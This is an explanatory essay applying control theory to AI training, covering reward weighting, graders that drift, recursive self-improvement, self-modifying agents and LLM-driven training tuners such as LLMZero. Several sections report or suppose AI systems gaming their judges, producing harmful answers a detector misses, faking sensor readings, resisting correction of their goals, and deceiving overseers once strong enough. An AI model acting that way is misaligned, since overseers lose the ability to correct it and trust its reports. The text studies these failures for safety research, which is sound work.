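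Stage-aware weighting fails in a different way, by giving little weight to rewards that vary little within a batch. If one answer in a batch of 512 is unsafe and each answer scores 0 or 1 for safety, the safety reward has a standard deviation of only 0.044. Next to another reward with a standard deviation of 0.5, it gets 8% of the weight, even though the batch contains the rare failure the developer wants to correct. If all answers score about 3 out of 10 for safety, with a standard deviation of 0.1, safety gets 6%, although every answer is bad. A multiplier with a threshold of 8 would keep rising. The rule falls back on equal weights only when all the rewards have almost stopped varying. He and colleagues let developers multiply the weights by fixed priorities, but this has little effect on a weight that is already near zero.

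A developer could add a floor to either rule, which is a form of projection. A simpler option would be to leave the safety goal out of the dynamic weighting and give it its own limit and multiplier. The safety weight would then depend on a measured failure rate instead of on how safety interacts with the other goals. This still requires a measurement that the model can improve only by behaving more safely. If the model learns to produce harmful answers that the harm detector misses, the measured violation falls, and the multiplier falls with it.

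## When the system can move its own target

The classical stability proofs assume that the designer writes the reference model and installs the sensor, and that the tuner changes neither. This assumption was easy to overlook because an autopilot like the MH-96 could not rewrite its reference model. An AI system can violate the assumption if it revises its own goals or helps train the grader that scores it.

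### Three showers

Suppose cold water enters a shower at 10 °C and should come out at 38 °C. The controller sets the heating from the target $r$, so the water comes out at

$$T = 10 + s\,\theta\,(r-10),$$

where $\theta$ is the gain and $s$ the strength of the boiler. With both equal to 1, the water is at 38 °C. Then the boiler loses a fifth of its strength, and the water drops to 32.4 °C. After each round, a tuner compares the thermometer with the target and changes one thing to remove the error.

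A tuner that can change only the gain raises $\theta$ to 1.25, which brings the water back to 38 °C. A tuner that can change only the target lowers it to 32.4 °C. The weak boiler then delivers 80% of the smaller temperature rise now required, the water comes out at 27.9 °C, and the tuner lowers the target again. A tuner that can change only the thermometer adds 5.6 °C to the reading.

| What the tuner changes | Error in round 1 | Error in round 2 | Error in round 10 | Water in round 10 |
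|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 5.6 | 0 | 0 | 38.0 °C |
| Target | 5.6 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 13.0 °C |
| Thermometer | 5.6 | 0 | 0 | 32.4 °C |

The squared error never rises in any of the three systems. With the moving target it shrinks by 36% per round, so it is a valid Lyapunov function. But the stable state in that system is cold water, since the error reaches zero only at 10 °C. The adjustable thermometer hides later faults too. If the boiler lost half its remaining strength, the water would fall to 21.2 °C, and one more correction would bring the display back to 38 °C.

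A second thermometer that the tuner cannot adjust, together with a record of the original target, would reveal both failures. Without them, a falling Lyapunov function does not guarantee that the water is approaching the original target temperature.

Sometimes a target should move, though. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, recommend a two-level scheme from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby for AI agents whose goals drift during long tasks. A fast inner loop keeps the system within an acceptable region, and a slow outer loop redraws that region after sustained violations. The shower with the moving target follows this scheme closely and still ends up cold, because a sustained violation looks the same whether the target is unreasonable or the boiler is weak. The outer loop needs another way to tell these cases apart, such as asking a person, which Wang and colleagues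 include as an option.

### Graders that drift

Something like the adjustable thermometer has already appeared in AI training. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes language models trained on school mathematics problems and rewarded according to a model's verdicts on their answers. In a four-billion-parameter model, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When the reward was instead based on comparing answers with the correct ones, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the judge's verdicts did not inflate.

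Freezing the judge would not have been enough. The researchers had the original judge grade wrong answers from before and after training, and the share it accepted rose from 65% to 89%. For an eight-billion-parameter model, whose judge had been the strictest at the start, the share rose from 44% to 93%. In control terms, the sensor had not changed, but the plant had learned to produce errors that the sensor missed.

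*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that a score can mislead even when no system is trying to exploit it. Suppose a benchmark counts the tasks a program solves within a time limit. A program solves 10 tasks in time and 90 others too slowly to count. Each revision lets the program solve one of the slow tasks in time but leaves it unable to solve another. After 45 revisions, the benchmark score has risen from 10 to 55, while the number of tasks the program can solve at all has fallen from 100 to 55. The paper recommends occasionally repeating the test with a longer time limit.

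If the grader changes, developers need to separate its effect on scores from the model's. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) suggests rescoring saved models with different versions of the grader. Suppose an early model scores 60 with the early grader, and a later model scores 75 with the later grader. If the early model scores 72 with the later grader, 12 of the 15 points came from the change of grader. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, add that fresh test questions are not enough if the grader shares the systematic errors of the one used in development.

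An improvement in a system's skills does not show that its new grader is valid. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) draws this conclusion from an experiment in which researchers removed the fixed references from a system that evolved its own metrics. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a case where AI-written code reviews became more favourable while the code got worse.

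*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for better AI agents and better graders at the same time. It freezes the grader for a period, then replaces it only if a challenger does better on a fixed set of examples with known answers. After a replacement, it erases every score that depended on the old grader. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, the resulting agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the agent from a search with a fixed grader.

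If each measured score is within $\eta$ of the grader's true quality, replacing the grader once can lower that quality by at most $2\eta$. If the measurements are fresh each time, these losses could add up, so ten replacements with $\eta=0.02$ could lower quality by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method is also weaker for tasks such as writing papers, where there are no known answers for the writer's own work. Co-evolved writers raised their acceptance rate from 21.8% to 40.5%, but the panel that accepted their papers also consisted of AI agents.

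### Steering through self-improvement

In *recursive self-improvement* (RSI), AI systems improve AI systems, including the methods that produce later improvements. One worry is that any small error in the first system's values will grow with each round. *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem*, a February 2025 blog post, compares this with trying to hit Mars by launching an unsteered rocket at exactly the right angle. That is hopeless, but hitting Mars is manageable if the rocket can measure and correct its course.

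A small calculation shows why the argument is attractive. Suppose each round multiplies any deviation from the desired values by 1.2. Without correction, the deviation is 38 times as large after 20 rounds. If developers remove 30% of the deviation before each round, the factor becomes $1.2\times0.7=0.84$, and only 3% remains after 20 rounds, so the starting point hardly matters, as the post claims.

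The accuracy of the sensor matters more. If every measurement is off by a constant $m$, this loop settles at a true deviation of $2.25m$. Removing 100% of the measured deviation still leaves a true deviation of $1.2m$. Any deviation that the sensor cannot detect grows 38-fold, as it would without feedback.

The post acknowledges that a controller needs a mathematical definition of the desired state. Readers objected that nobody has one for human values. In response, the post proposes starting with a reasonably well-aligned model and keeping it in a stable region, and it suggests that some current models may be close enough. But if the starting model defines the target, its errors become permanent, because the controller will counteract any move away from them. The loop then loses much of the insensitivity to starting conditions that made it attractive.

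Developers might hold only part of the target fixed and let the system adjust the rest. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes a stack of goals with an unchangeable safety constitution at the top, followed by the agent's founding mission, its owner's goal, an improvement goal and the current task. Lower goals may narrow higher ones but not override them, and changes to the mission need the owner's approval. The scheme still depends on a sensor that can reliably tell whether a new subgoal narrows a higher goal or overrides it.

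**The sensors.** In principle, developers can read all of a model's weights and internal activity, whereas rocket engineers cannot measure the whole atmosphere. The post admits that using this access will probably take large advances in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models. One reader argued that a reliable measure of alignment would make control theory unnecessary, since developers could follow its gradient to the target. Control theory would still be needed, because gradient descent is itself a feedback loop and can become unstable, but the reader is right that the measure is the hard part. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) likewise holds that a self-improvement loop can be no better than the signal it uses in place of human judgment.

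*SAHOO* (2026) tries to build such a sensor by combining several signals of drift across rounds of self-improvement, with penalties for violated constraints. Adding signals helps only if they detect drift that the others miss. A system under pressure to keep all the signals low may also learn to lower them without reducing the drift, as the mathematics models learned to satisfy only their judge.

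**Simple controllers and unknown dynamics.** The post points out that a thermostat can control a room whose heat flows it could never calculate. Ashby's law of requisite variety, which Wang and colleagues restate, limits what such a simple controller can do. A controller with only two responses to eight different disturbances will leave at least four different outcomes. A thermostat works because it only has to keep one number, the temperature, near its target. Whether a simple controller could keep an AI system aligned depends on how many independent ways its values could go wrong, which nobody knows.

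Other readers objected that there is no physics of self-improvement to plot a course with. The post requires only actuators whose effects have a known direction, so that turning a dial marked "left" moves the system left. That is the first of the four conditions behind the 1980 stability proofs, and the other three matter too. Even the direction of an effect can change, as it does when the learning rate affects the loss. Between rounds, developers could at least test each actuator on a copy of the model.

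**Small steps.** Control engineers often use a linear approximation, which works as long as the system stays near its target. The post argues that good control keeps the system there, which keeps control easy. But self-improvement happens in finite jumps, and new abilities may appear suddenly. If one round multiplied deviations by 3 instead of 1.2, they would still be 2.1 times as large after the 30% correction. Smaller rounds would reduce this risk, but even a small change to a model could take it past an important capability threshold.

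**Short delays.** In the example, if the measurement is current, any correction between 17% and 183% of the measured deviation keeps the loop stable. If the measurement is three rounds old, the correction must be between 17% and 31%. If it is five rounds old, no fixed percentage keeps the loop stable. A controller that also accounted for its own recent corrections could do better, but it would need a good estimate of how fast deviations grow.

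The post proposes to deal with delay by pausing the AI after each round until the measurements are done. This is its best argument, because a pilot cannot stop an aircraft in mid-air to inspect it. The post also expects each round to take weeks or months, long enough for people to take part. However, it describes halting AI progress as unrealistic, given the money invested. The same financial pressure would discourage long pauses between rounds, though each pause would cost less than a general halt.

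The most serious objection comes from the many pessimists who expect the first such AI to have the wrong goals from the start, rather than to acquire them through small errors that grow. They expect it to accept correction only while it is too weak to resist. Feedback would then seem to work for many rounds and fail once the AI could deceive the sensors or disable the actuators. The post's plan assumes away this case by starting with a model that is already well aligned and willing to accept correction. A pause helps only if the AI hides nothing during the inspection.

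*Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* argues that feedback is itself dangerous because a system that sees the results of its actions can optimise without human help. It proposes a moratorium on AI that improves itself or trains other AI with no person in the loop, which its author guesses would make people perhaps 20% safer. The author admits that two open-loop systems can combine into a closed loop, and that a closed-loop system can be mistaken for an open one. A commenter replied that process plants have used closed-loop control with neural networks since the 1990s, with strict limits on how far and how fast the controller may act. The essay conflicts less with the post than it seems to, because it mainly objects to feedback that improves an AI's performance without human judgment, while the post calls for feedback that corrects the AI's values and leaves time for people to intervene.

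### Agents that can choose their own goals

Whether an AI would resist having its goals changed depends partly on how it evaluates the change. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) studied this mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At every step, their agent chooses an action in the world and the utility function, or scoring rule, that it will use next. It adds up its expected scores, multiplying a score $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1.

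Their example is a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug. By typing a certain command, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum score of 1. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, and the agent expects an average score of 0.5 per step if it keeps trying to win, but only 0.1 by its original standard if it stops caring. It can evaluate the change in three ways:

| How the agent evaluates the future | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it | Choice |
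|---|---|---|---|
| By its future goal | 5 | 10 | Changes it |
| By its current goal, but assuming its behaviour stays the same | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| By its current goal, and predicting its changed behaviour | 5 | 1 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues call these agents hedonistic, ignorant and realistic. They prove that always switching to the trivial goal is optimal for the hedonistic agent. This is the same problem as the shower with the moving target. The ignorant agent may damage itself by accident because it assigns the options equal value. The realistic agent only makes changes that don't reduce its expected performance on the original goal. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved that an agent will keep its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict improvement. The proof by Everitt and colleagues also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

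The proof covers changes to the target but not to the sensor. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent might still alter the chess program to report wins that never happened. The agent's utility function would stay the same, but its input would be false.

Keeping a goal is also harmful if the goal is wrong. A realistic agent resists its designers' attempts to correct its utility function, and it may stop itself from learning better values. This conflicts with the feedback-control argument, which requires a plant that accepts correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) therefore looks for goals under which an agent neither protects its goals from authorised updates nor tries to change them. It tests for an incentive to tamper by capping the value of the future after a goal change at what it would have been under the old goal. If the cap alters which actions are best, the agent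 stood to gain from the change itself. For the hedonistic chess player, the cap lowers the value of changing the goal from 10 to 5, so changing it is no longer better than keeping it. The paper also defines a recursive version, in which any agents the AI has reason to create must accept updates too.

The 2016 result assumes an agent that always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, dropped this assumption. If an agent's choices can fall short of the best by up to $\epsilon$, then after $t$ steps its worst-case loss of future value is

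$$\min\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

Discounting causes the growth. Harm $t-1$ steps ahead is weighted by $\gamma^{t-1}$, so an agent that overlooks losses of $\epsilon$ today can accept a self-modification that does far more damage later. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the possible loss grows tenfold about every 22 steps and reaches the maximum of 10 after 67 steps. Errors of knowledge don't cause this growth. If the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.01, the worst-case loss stays at 0.2 however long it runs.

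These are worst cases for agents that can change themselves in any way at any time, with nobody to correct them. Tětek and colleagues do not predict that real systems will deteriorate this fast, and they present the result as a reason to study correction. The result still weakens the hope that a capable AI will preserve good goals simply because it has reason to.

### Why goal weights need more protection than learning rates

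A tuner that changes the learning rate can ruin a training run, but it cannot make the ruined run count as a success, because the loss that measures the result stays the same. Goal weights, however, are part of the measure. Suppose a model scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, and each has a weight of 0.5, for a total of 0.70. If a tuner changes the weights to 0.9 and 0.1, the total rises to 0.86 although the model has not changed. A tuner that maximises this total is in the same position as the hedonistic agent, and it will move all the weight to whichever goal already scores best.

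Now suppose that training with the new weights raises helpfulness to 0.95 and lowers safety to 0.3. The total is 0.885 under the new weights, but under the old ones it has fallen from 0.70 to 0.625. The realistic agent judges a change by the old weights. The comparison should always use the weights that people originally approved. If each change is judged only by the weights that the previous change set, with a small tolerance for noise, many small losses can add up without any single change failing.

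A multiplier passes this test more easily than the other weighting rules because its weight changes while the limit it enforces stays fixed. It is more like the shower that tunes only its gain, as long as the tuner cannot change the limit or the harm detector. The KL penalty is similar while its reference model stays fixed. If a tuner could replace the reference with the latest model, the measured distance would drop to zero each time, and the model could move arbitrarily far from where it started without exceeding the target distance.

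## AI agents that redesign their own training

A tuner that follows a formula changes one or two numbers, in ways its designer can list in advance. An AI agent can read the whole record of a training run, judge what is going wrong, and choose new values for many settings at once. Control engineers do something similar when they fit a model to a plant's data, redesign the controller for that model, and repeat. This cycle can destabilise a plant even if every model fits its data and every redesign is correct for its model, because a model can be accurate enough for some controllers but not for others.

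### A good model at the wrong gain

Take two plants that differ by one short lag,

$$P_1 = \frac{1}{s+1}, \qquad P_2 = \frac{1}{(s+1)(0.1s+1)},$$

each with a controller $u = k(r-y)$ that multiplies the error by a gain $k$. At $k=1$ the two are hard to tell apart. After a step of 1 in the command, both outputs rise smoothly to 0.5 and never differ by more than about 0.06 on the way. At $k=100$ the first plant settles within a twentieth of a second without overshooting. The second overshoots by 58% and swings about five times a second for most of a second.

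Now suppose the real plant has a further lag of 0.01 seconds. The loop's own motions then satisfy

$$(s+1)(0.1s+1)(0.01s+1) + k = 0.001s^3 + 0.111s^2 + 1.11s + 1 + k = 0.$$

By the Routh–Hurwitz test, the loop is stable only if $0.111\times1.11$ exceeds $0.001(1+k)$, so the gain $k$ must be below about 122. With either $P_1$ or $P_2$ as the model, the loop is stable for every positive gain.

Suppose an engineer starts at a gain of 1, where $P_1$ fits the data well. Raising the gain to 10 produces an unexpected overshoot of 18%, so the engineer refits the model and gets $P_2$, which also fits well. The engineer wants a steady error of half a percent, which takes a gain of about 200, and $P_2$ gives no reason to avoid it. At that gain, the real plant oscillates, and each swing is about 50% larger than the one before. A smaller increase would have revealed the lag missing from $P_2$ before the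 oscillations began to grow. At a gain of 60, $P_2$ predicts an overshoot of 49%, but the real plant overshoots by about 70%.

Training curves can mislead in the same way. The loss that caused repeated spikes in hypergradient descent has a shallow direction with curvature 1 and a steep direction with curvature 100. At a learning rate of 0.005, the steep direction's contribution to the loss practically vanishes within 50 steps. The curve then suggests that the learning rate could be 400 times higher, but training becomes unstable if it is more than four times higher.

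### LLMZero

In June 2026, Fang and colleagues published LLMZero, an Amazon system in which an agent tunes another model's training, not its own. In one case, the agent raised a KL penalty fivefold after a sudden jump in the KL loss. In the main experiments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 redesigned the GRPO training of Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. The reward stays fixed during the search.

The system divides training into phases and stores them as a tree. After each phase, a proposer agent reads summaries and plots of the reward, KL divergence, gradient size and other measurements. It writes a diagnosis, proposes new settings, and chooses a saved model from which to continue. A second agent checks the running phase every 15 minutes and stops it if it seems unlikely to beat the best result so far. It stopped 62% of the phases. The system uses a search rule to choose which branch to extend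 next, balancing branches with high scores against those it has rarely tried.

Fang and colleagues gave the system up to 16 phases on each of four tasks, with 5,000 questions for training, 500 for validation and 500 for the final test. They compared it with a fixed recipe from earlier projects, eight runs with random settings, and a grid of eight runs with different learning rates and adapter sizes. They also tried a general-purpose agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 that planned its own work.

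| Test accuracy (%) | Before training | Fixed recipe | Random search | General agent | LLMZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 16.9 | 33.0 | 39.4 | 37.0 | 40.5 |
| Biomedical questions | 31.6 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 42.6 |
| Music theory | 51.4 | 65.8 | 74.4 | 80.0 | 82.2 |
| General science | 53.6 | 53.2 | 55.8 | 56.6 | 58.5 |

LLMZero scored 6% to 15% higher than grid search in relative terms. With 500 test questions, each score has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so its 1.1-point lead over random search in chemistry may be due to chance. The 7.8-point lead in music theory is hard to explain by chance, though each result comes from a single search.

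In chemistry, the 16-fold jump in the KL loss came in the second phase, while the average answer grew from 1,630 to 2,278 tokens. The proposer raised the KL penalty, halved the learning rate, lowered the sampling temperature and narrowed the clip range. Validation accuracy rose from 31.0% to 33.2%. Two phases later, the gradients had become tiny and progress had stopped, so the proposer raised both the learning rate and the KL penalty, reasoning that the penalty would keep the larger steps from causing divergence. Accuracy reached 35.6%.

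On music theory, after a good first phase, the proposer tightened five settings at once, including lowering the learning rate and doubling the KL penalty. Validation accuracy fell from 70.0% to 67.2%. The proposer concluded that it had constrained training too much and reversed most of the changes, and accuracy rose to 83.0%. It then tightened settings again, and accuracy reached 87.0%.

The evidence for the diagnosis is weak, even though the reversal looks like a textbook correction. The fall of 2.8 points amounts to 14 questions out of 500. The tight phase lasted 20 steps and the loosened phase lasted 100, so some of the recovery may come from training five times as long.

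In general science, the proposer doubled the learning rate, which caused a jump in KL divergence, and then tightened the settings in response. The model's outputs lost most of their variety. As this happened, validation accuracy rose slightly while accuracy on the hidden test fell. The proposer responded to the low entropy by loosening the settings again, and the test score recovered but did not surpass its earlier peak.

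In all four of the best strategies, the permitted answer length and the number of answers per question only went up, while the learning rate and the temperature went up and down. The KL penalty changed in 12 of 13 transitions. Fang and colleagues cautiously suggest that settings like answer length and number of answers should grow steadily, and that the others should be free to move both ways.

Fang and colleagues also replayed the music-theory schedule on the other three tasks, without adjusting it in response to the new runs. It scored 41.3% in chemistry and 58.3% in general science, about the same as LLMZero's own searches there, but only 36.2% on the biomedical questions, less than the fixed recipe. So on two of the three tasks, feedback added nothing measurable once a good schedule was available. But the agent had needed feedback to find that schedule, and a developer could not have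 known in advance which task would be the exception.

### Going back to a saved model

Rollback does for a whole phase what the null step does for a single update, and it makes large changes much less dangerous. The engineer who chose a gain of 200 may have broken the plant, whereas an LLMZero phase that diverges wastes some hours of computing, and the next phase can start from an earlier copy of the model.

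LLMZero restores only the weights and resets the optimiser's internal state, such as its momentum, so that the updates that led to the failure do not carry over into the new phase. A saved model can still be a bad starting point, so the system must also begin some runs from scratch, without showing the proposer the checkpoints. This precaution never mattered on the four main tasks. But when Fang and colleagues deliberately started a smaller model with a KL penalty ten times too high, the best run from scratch reached 56.1%, compared with 51.5% for the best run descended from the bad start.

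Rollback works only if the developer can recognise which copy is better. In the general-science run, the collapsed model had the better validation score. Choosing the model with the highest of many scores also tends to overstate its ability. If 16 models were equally good and their errors independent, the best score on 500 questions would be almost 4 percentage points too high on average. LLMZero's final music theory model scored 87.0% in validation and 82.2% in the test, and its final general-science model scored 64.0% and 58.5%. Selection probably explains some of those gaps, although the validation and test questions may also differ in difficulty.

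The quality of the tuner also matters. In a smaller version of the music task, ordinary GRPO without any search reached 44.0%. LLMZero reached 61.5% with Claude Opus 4.8 as its agent, 55.5% with Sonnet 4.6 and 39.5% with Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the three. With Opus, it reached 49.5% when the agent saw the reward but no other measurements. The test had only 200 questions, so Haiku may not be worse than no tuner, but it evidently didn't help.

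### One change at a time

*TrainExplorer*, published in November 2026, lets agents choose the data and the training method as well as the settings. The agents carry out *post-training*, the stage that turns a model trained on general text into one that can perform particular tasks. A planning agent first draws up candidate methods from a library of more than 300 papers. One agent then proposes a change to a single component of the pipeline, another writes and runs the code, and a third compares the result with the previous version.

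PostTrainBench pairs each of seven tasks with each of four small models and allows ten hours on one graphics processor per pair. TrainExplorer scored 39.0 on this benchmark. Claude Code with the same underlying model, GLM-5.2, scored 31.7, and OpenAI's Codex with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.2. The instruction-tuned versions that the small models' developers had released scored 51.1. In a test on the smallest model, allowing several components to change at once lowered the score from 37.8 to 34.2.

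Changing one setting at a time seems to contradict LLMZero, whose most successful transitions each changed at least three. The reason for changing one at a time is the same as for persistent excitation. If an agent always raises the learning rate and the KL penalty together, it cannot separate their effects using its data. But some improvements require a joint change. Suppose raising the learning rate alone lowers the score by 2 points, raising the penalty alone lowers it by 1, and raising both increases it by 3. An agent that tries single changes and keeps only improvements will never find the combination.

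The two systems are more similar than they appear, because a TrainExplorer component contains a method with its whole configuration. A single intervention can therefore change both the learning rate and the KL penalty, as long as it does not change the data. A sensible compromise for other systems would be to let the agent change related settings together, then undo the changes one by one in copies of the run to see which ones mattered.

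TrainExplorer keeps the highest-scoring model from its search and then evaluates it three more times. Repeating the evaluation reduces the effect of random variation in the model's answers, but the model still has the advantage of having been selected on the benchmark. TrainExplorer's 2.8-point lead over Codex is therefore less certain than it appears.

### A controller for difficulty

A closed loop over training can use a fixed rule instead of an agent. Pant, Tonmoy and Fu (2026), in *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?*, used such a rule to control the difficulty of training problems. Difficulty matters because, under GRPO, the model learns almost nothing from problems it always solves or always fails.

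They trained a three-billion-parameter model on Countdown puzzles with two to five numbers. On a scale from 0 for the easiest level to 3 for the hardest, the centre of the training mix after $t$ of $T$ steps is at $3(t/T)^\beta$. Every 100 steps, the controller tests the model on 100 held-out puzzles per level and updates

$$\beta \leftarrow 0.7\,\beta + 0.3\,\text{clip}(0.5 - 0.5\,u,\ 0.35,\ 0.70).$$

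The signal $u$ is positive when the model's accuracy is above the expected level and negative when it is below. A lower $\beta$ brings harder puzzles sooner. A second rule widens the mix when the model starts to fail at easier levels it had mastered.

When $u$ is zero, $\beta$ drifts back to 0.5, its value in the standard schedule. This is the leak towards a known good setting that control theorists added to adaptive controllers in the 1980s. The controller also works within tight limits. Halfway through training, it can move the centre of the mix only between about 1.85 and 2.35, compared with 2.12 under the standard schedule. Without such limits, a strict controller could reach a deadlock in which the model gets only easy puzzles because it fails the hard ones, and never gets the practice it needs to solve them.

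Average accuracy over four training runs was 42.4% with the controller, 35.0% with the standard schedule and 26.4% without a curriculum. The controller beat the standard schedule in all four runs, which would happen by chance one time in 16. Pant and colleagues don't claim statistical significance, and they had used one of the four random seeds to calibrate the controller. In the most successful run, fixing the width of the mix lowered accuracy from 58.9% to 26.2%, a sign of how erratic these runs are. More convincingly, plain GRPO collapsed to 7.7% in two runs, while the controller never ended below 25%.

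### Models that choose their own updates

LLMZero's proposer is a separate model, so a collapse in training does not degrade it. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) instead trains a language model to write *self-edits*, which specify the data for updating the model's own weights and, optionally, the training settings. In one experiment, on simplified visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark, the model chose the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, and which tokens counted in the loss. In another, it rewrote passages as training data and learned new facts better from them than from synthetic data generated by the larger GPT-4.1.

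The self-edits could in principle be any code, but *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that both its own system and the earlier one restrict them to data and settings, while the procedure that applies the update stays fixed. This restriction is sensible because the tuner in these systems is part of the plant, so a bad update can damage the model that has to write the next one. The LLMZero tests with weaker agents suggest how much harm this might do. The model can still be rolled back, but some process outside it has to decide when.

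*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* classified 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that nearly all study systems that improve against a fixed external evaluator, with people checking the outcome. Systems that rewrite their own evaluator without human review were rare. The survey covers only the work that leading AI companies publish, so it may miss the most advanced systems.

### A monitor for any learner

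An agent's reasoning is too complicated for a stability proof like those of 1980. In 2004, Ng and Kim proposed in *Stable adaptive control with online learning* to check each controller the learner suggests, instead of proving the learner stable. Their plant is linear, and its state $x$ changes according to $x_{t+1} = D_t x_t + w_t$, where $w_t$ is a disturbance and the matrix $D_t$ depends on the controller in use.

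Checking that each controller is stable is not enough. They give an example with two controllers that produce the matrices

$$D_{\text{odd}} = \begin{pmatrix}0.9 & 0\\ 10 & 0.9\end{pmatrix}, \qquad D_{\text{even}} = \begin{pmatrix}0.9 & 10\\ 0 & 0.9\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the system starts in the state (1, 0) and the learner keeps using the first controller, the second component rises to about 39 and then decays. But if the learner alternates between the two controllers, the first controller adds ten times the first component to the second, and the other controller adds ten times the second component to the first, so the state grows about a hundredfold every two steps.

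The same thing can happen to a learning rate. On the loss $x^2/2$ with a momentum of 0.9, training follows

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta_t x_t + 0.9\,(x_t - x_{t-1}).$$

Learning rates of 1.5 and 2.5 are both stable when held constant, with deviations shrinking by about 5% per step on average. If a tuner switches between them at every step, the deviations grow by 50% every two steps. Testing each rate separately would not reveal this instability.

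Ng and Kim's monitor therefore looks at a window of the last $N$ steps. When the learner proposes a controller with matrix $\hat D$, the monitor accepts it only if

$$\big\|\hat D^{\,j}\, D_{t-1} D_{t-2} \cdots D_{t-N+j}\big\| \le 1-\varepsilon \quad\text{for } j=1,\dots,N.$$

The norm is the largest factor by which the product can stretch any state. In effect, the test checks what would happen if the new controller stayed in place for one step, two steps, and so on up to $N$. The controller passes only if any earlier disturbance would shrink over every such window. If it fails, the old controller stays. Ng and Kim prove that the state then remains bounded whatever the learner does, if disturbances are bounded, the learner's gains are limited, and the system starts with a stable controller.

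With $N=150$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the monitor limited the alternating learner to switching about once every 140 steps, and the state stayed within a few units. Without the monitor, the state reached about $10^{100}$ within 100 steps. The proof guarantees much less than this result shows, since its bound on the state in this example is more than $10^{159}$ times the size of the disturbance.

Another simulation used a Boeing 747 whose controller estimated the noise in its sensors by gradient steps. Rarely, a step overshot and made an estimated variance negative. The design software then returned a filter that ignored every measurement, and the aircraft went into growing oscillations. The monitor rejected the faulty filter, although it had not been designed to check for this specific bug.

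It could do so because it had the correct matrices for the aircraft. A monitor that used $P_2$ as its model would not flag a gain of 200. Ng and Kim suggest checking every plausible version of the plant, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the window. For a neural network, the matrices would have billions of rows and would change during training. A developer could at most track a few of the steepest directions, which would detect some unstable learning rates but not a slow drift in what the model learns to do.

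### A validation margin and a cap on capacity

A change can keep the system stable without making it better. To check for improvement, *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) proposes two gates that every change must pass. The first requires the error on a validation set to fall by at least $2\varepsilon+\tau$. The second requires the new model to belong to a fixed family of models with limited *capacity*, a measure of how many examples the family can fit regardless of how they are labelled.

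The second gate is what makes the first one reliable. An agent that may keep enlarging its model can eventually match any finite set of answers by accident. If the family's capacity is at most $K$, then with high probability the validation error of every model in it lies within

$$\varepsilon \approx \sqrt{\frac{K+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

of its true error, where $n$ is the number of validation examples and $\delta$ the accepted chance of failure. The old model may be up to $\varepsilon$ better than it looked and the new one up to $\varepsilon$ worse, so a measured gain of $2\varepsilon+\tau$ is a true gain of at least $\tau$. The number of accepted changes is then limited too. If the error starts at 30% and no model in the family can get below 10%, a $\tau$ of 1 point allows at most 20 changes. The agent can use the same validation set for all of them if the developer fixed the family and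 the thresholds before looking at it.

The required margin is large in practice. With a capacity of 100 and 10,000 validation examples, $\varepsilon$ is about 10 points, ignoring constant factors, so only improvements of more than 20 points would pass. A simpler bound applies if there are only 16 candidate models, all chosen before anyone sees the validation set. With LLMZero's 500 questions and 95% confidence, that bound still requires a gain of more than 16 points, so even the 15.8-point recovery in music theory would have failed. A test that compares the two models question by question could require a smaller gain, but 500 questions cannot reliably confirm improvements of one or two points.

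Changing only the learning rate does not change capacity, so the second gate does not constrain it. Wang and colleagues show that in this case the expected gap between training and true error grows at most like $Me^{bM}$, where $M$ is the sum of all learning rates used and $b$ is an upper limit on the curvature of the loss. If $bM$ rises from 1 to 10 with $b$ fixed, the bound becomes about 81,000 times larger, which supports capping $M$. However, the proof excludes schedules that are sensitive to the training data, such as those produced by an agent that reads training curves. All these results also assume that the data come from one fixed distribution, but in reinforcement learning the distribution changes with the model.

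### No gate can be perfect

Both tests reject some good changes to avoid bad ones. *The Self-Improvement Problem*, from October 2026, proves that no fully general gate can avoid this tradeoff. Suppose that a program scores 1 if it eventually prints 1, and 0 otherwise, and that the current program scores 0. For any automatic gate that always reaches a decision, someone can write a candidate program that runs the gate on its own code, then prints 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. (A standard theorem of computability ensures that a program can refer to its own code in this way.) The gate therefore either accepts a change that improves nothing or rejects an improvement.

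Adding randomness to the gate does not help, because a computer could calculate the gate's probability of accepting a candidate and use that as a new gate without randomness. Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to find but does not eliminate it. Searching a list of proposals for one good change, instead of judging each proposal, has the same problem.

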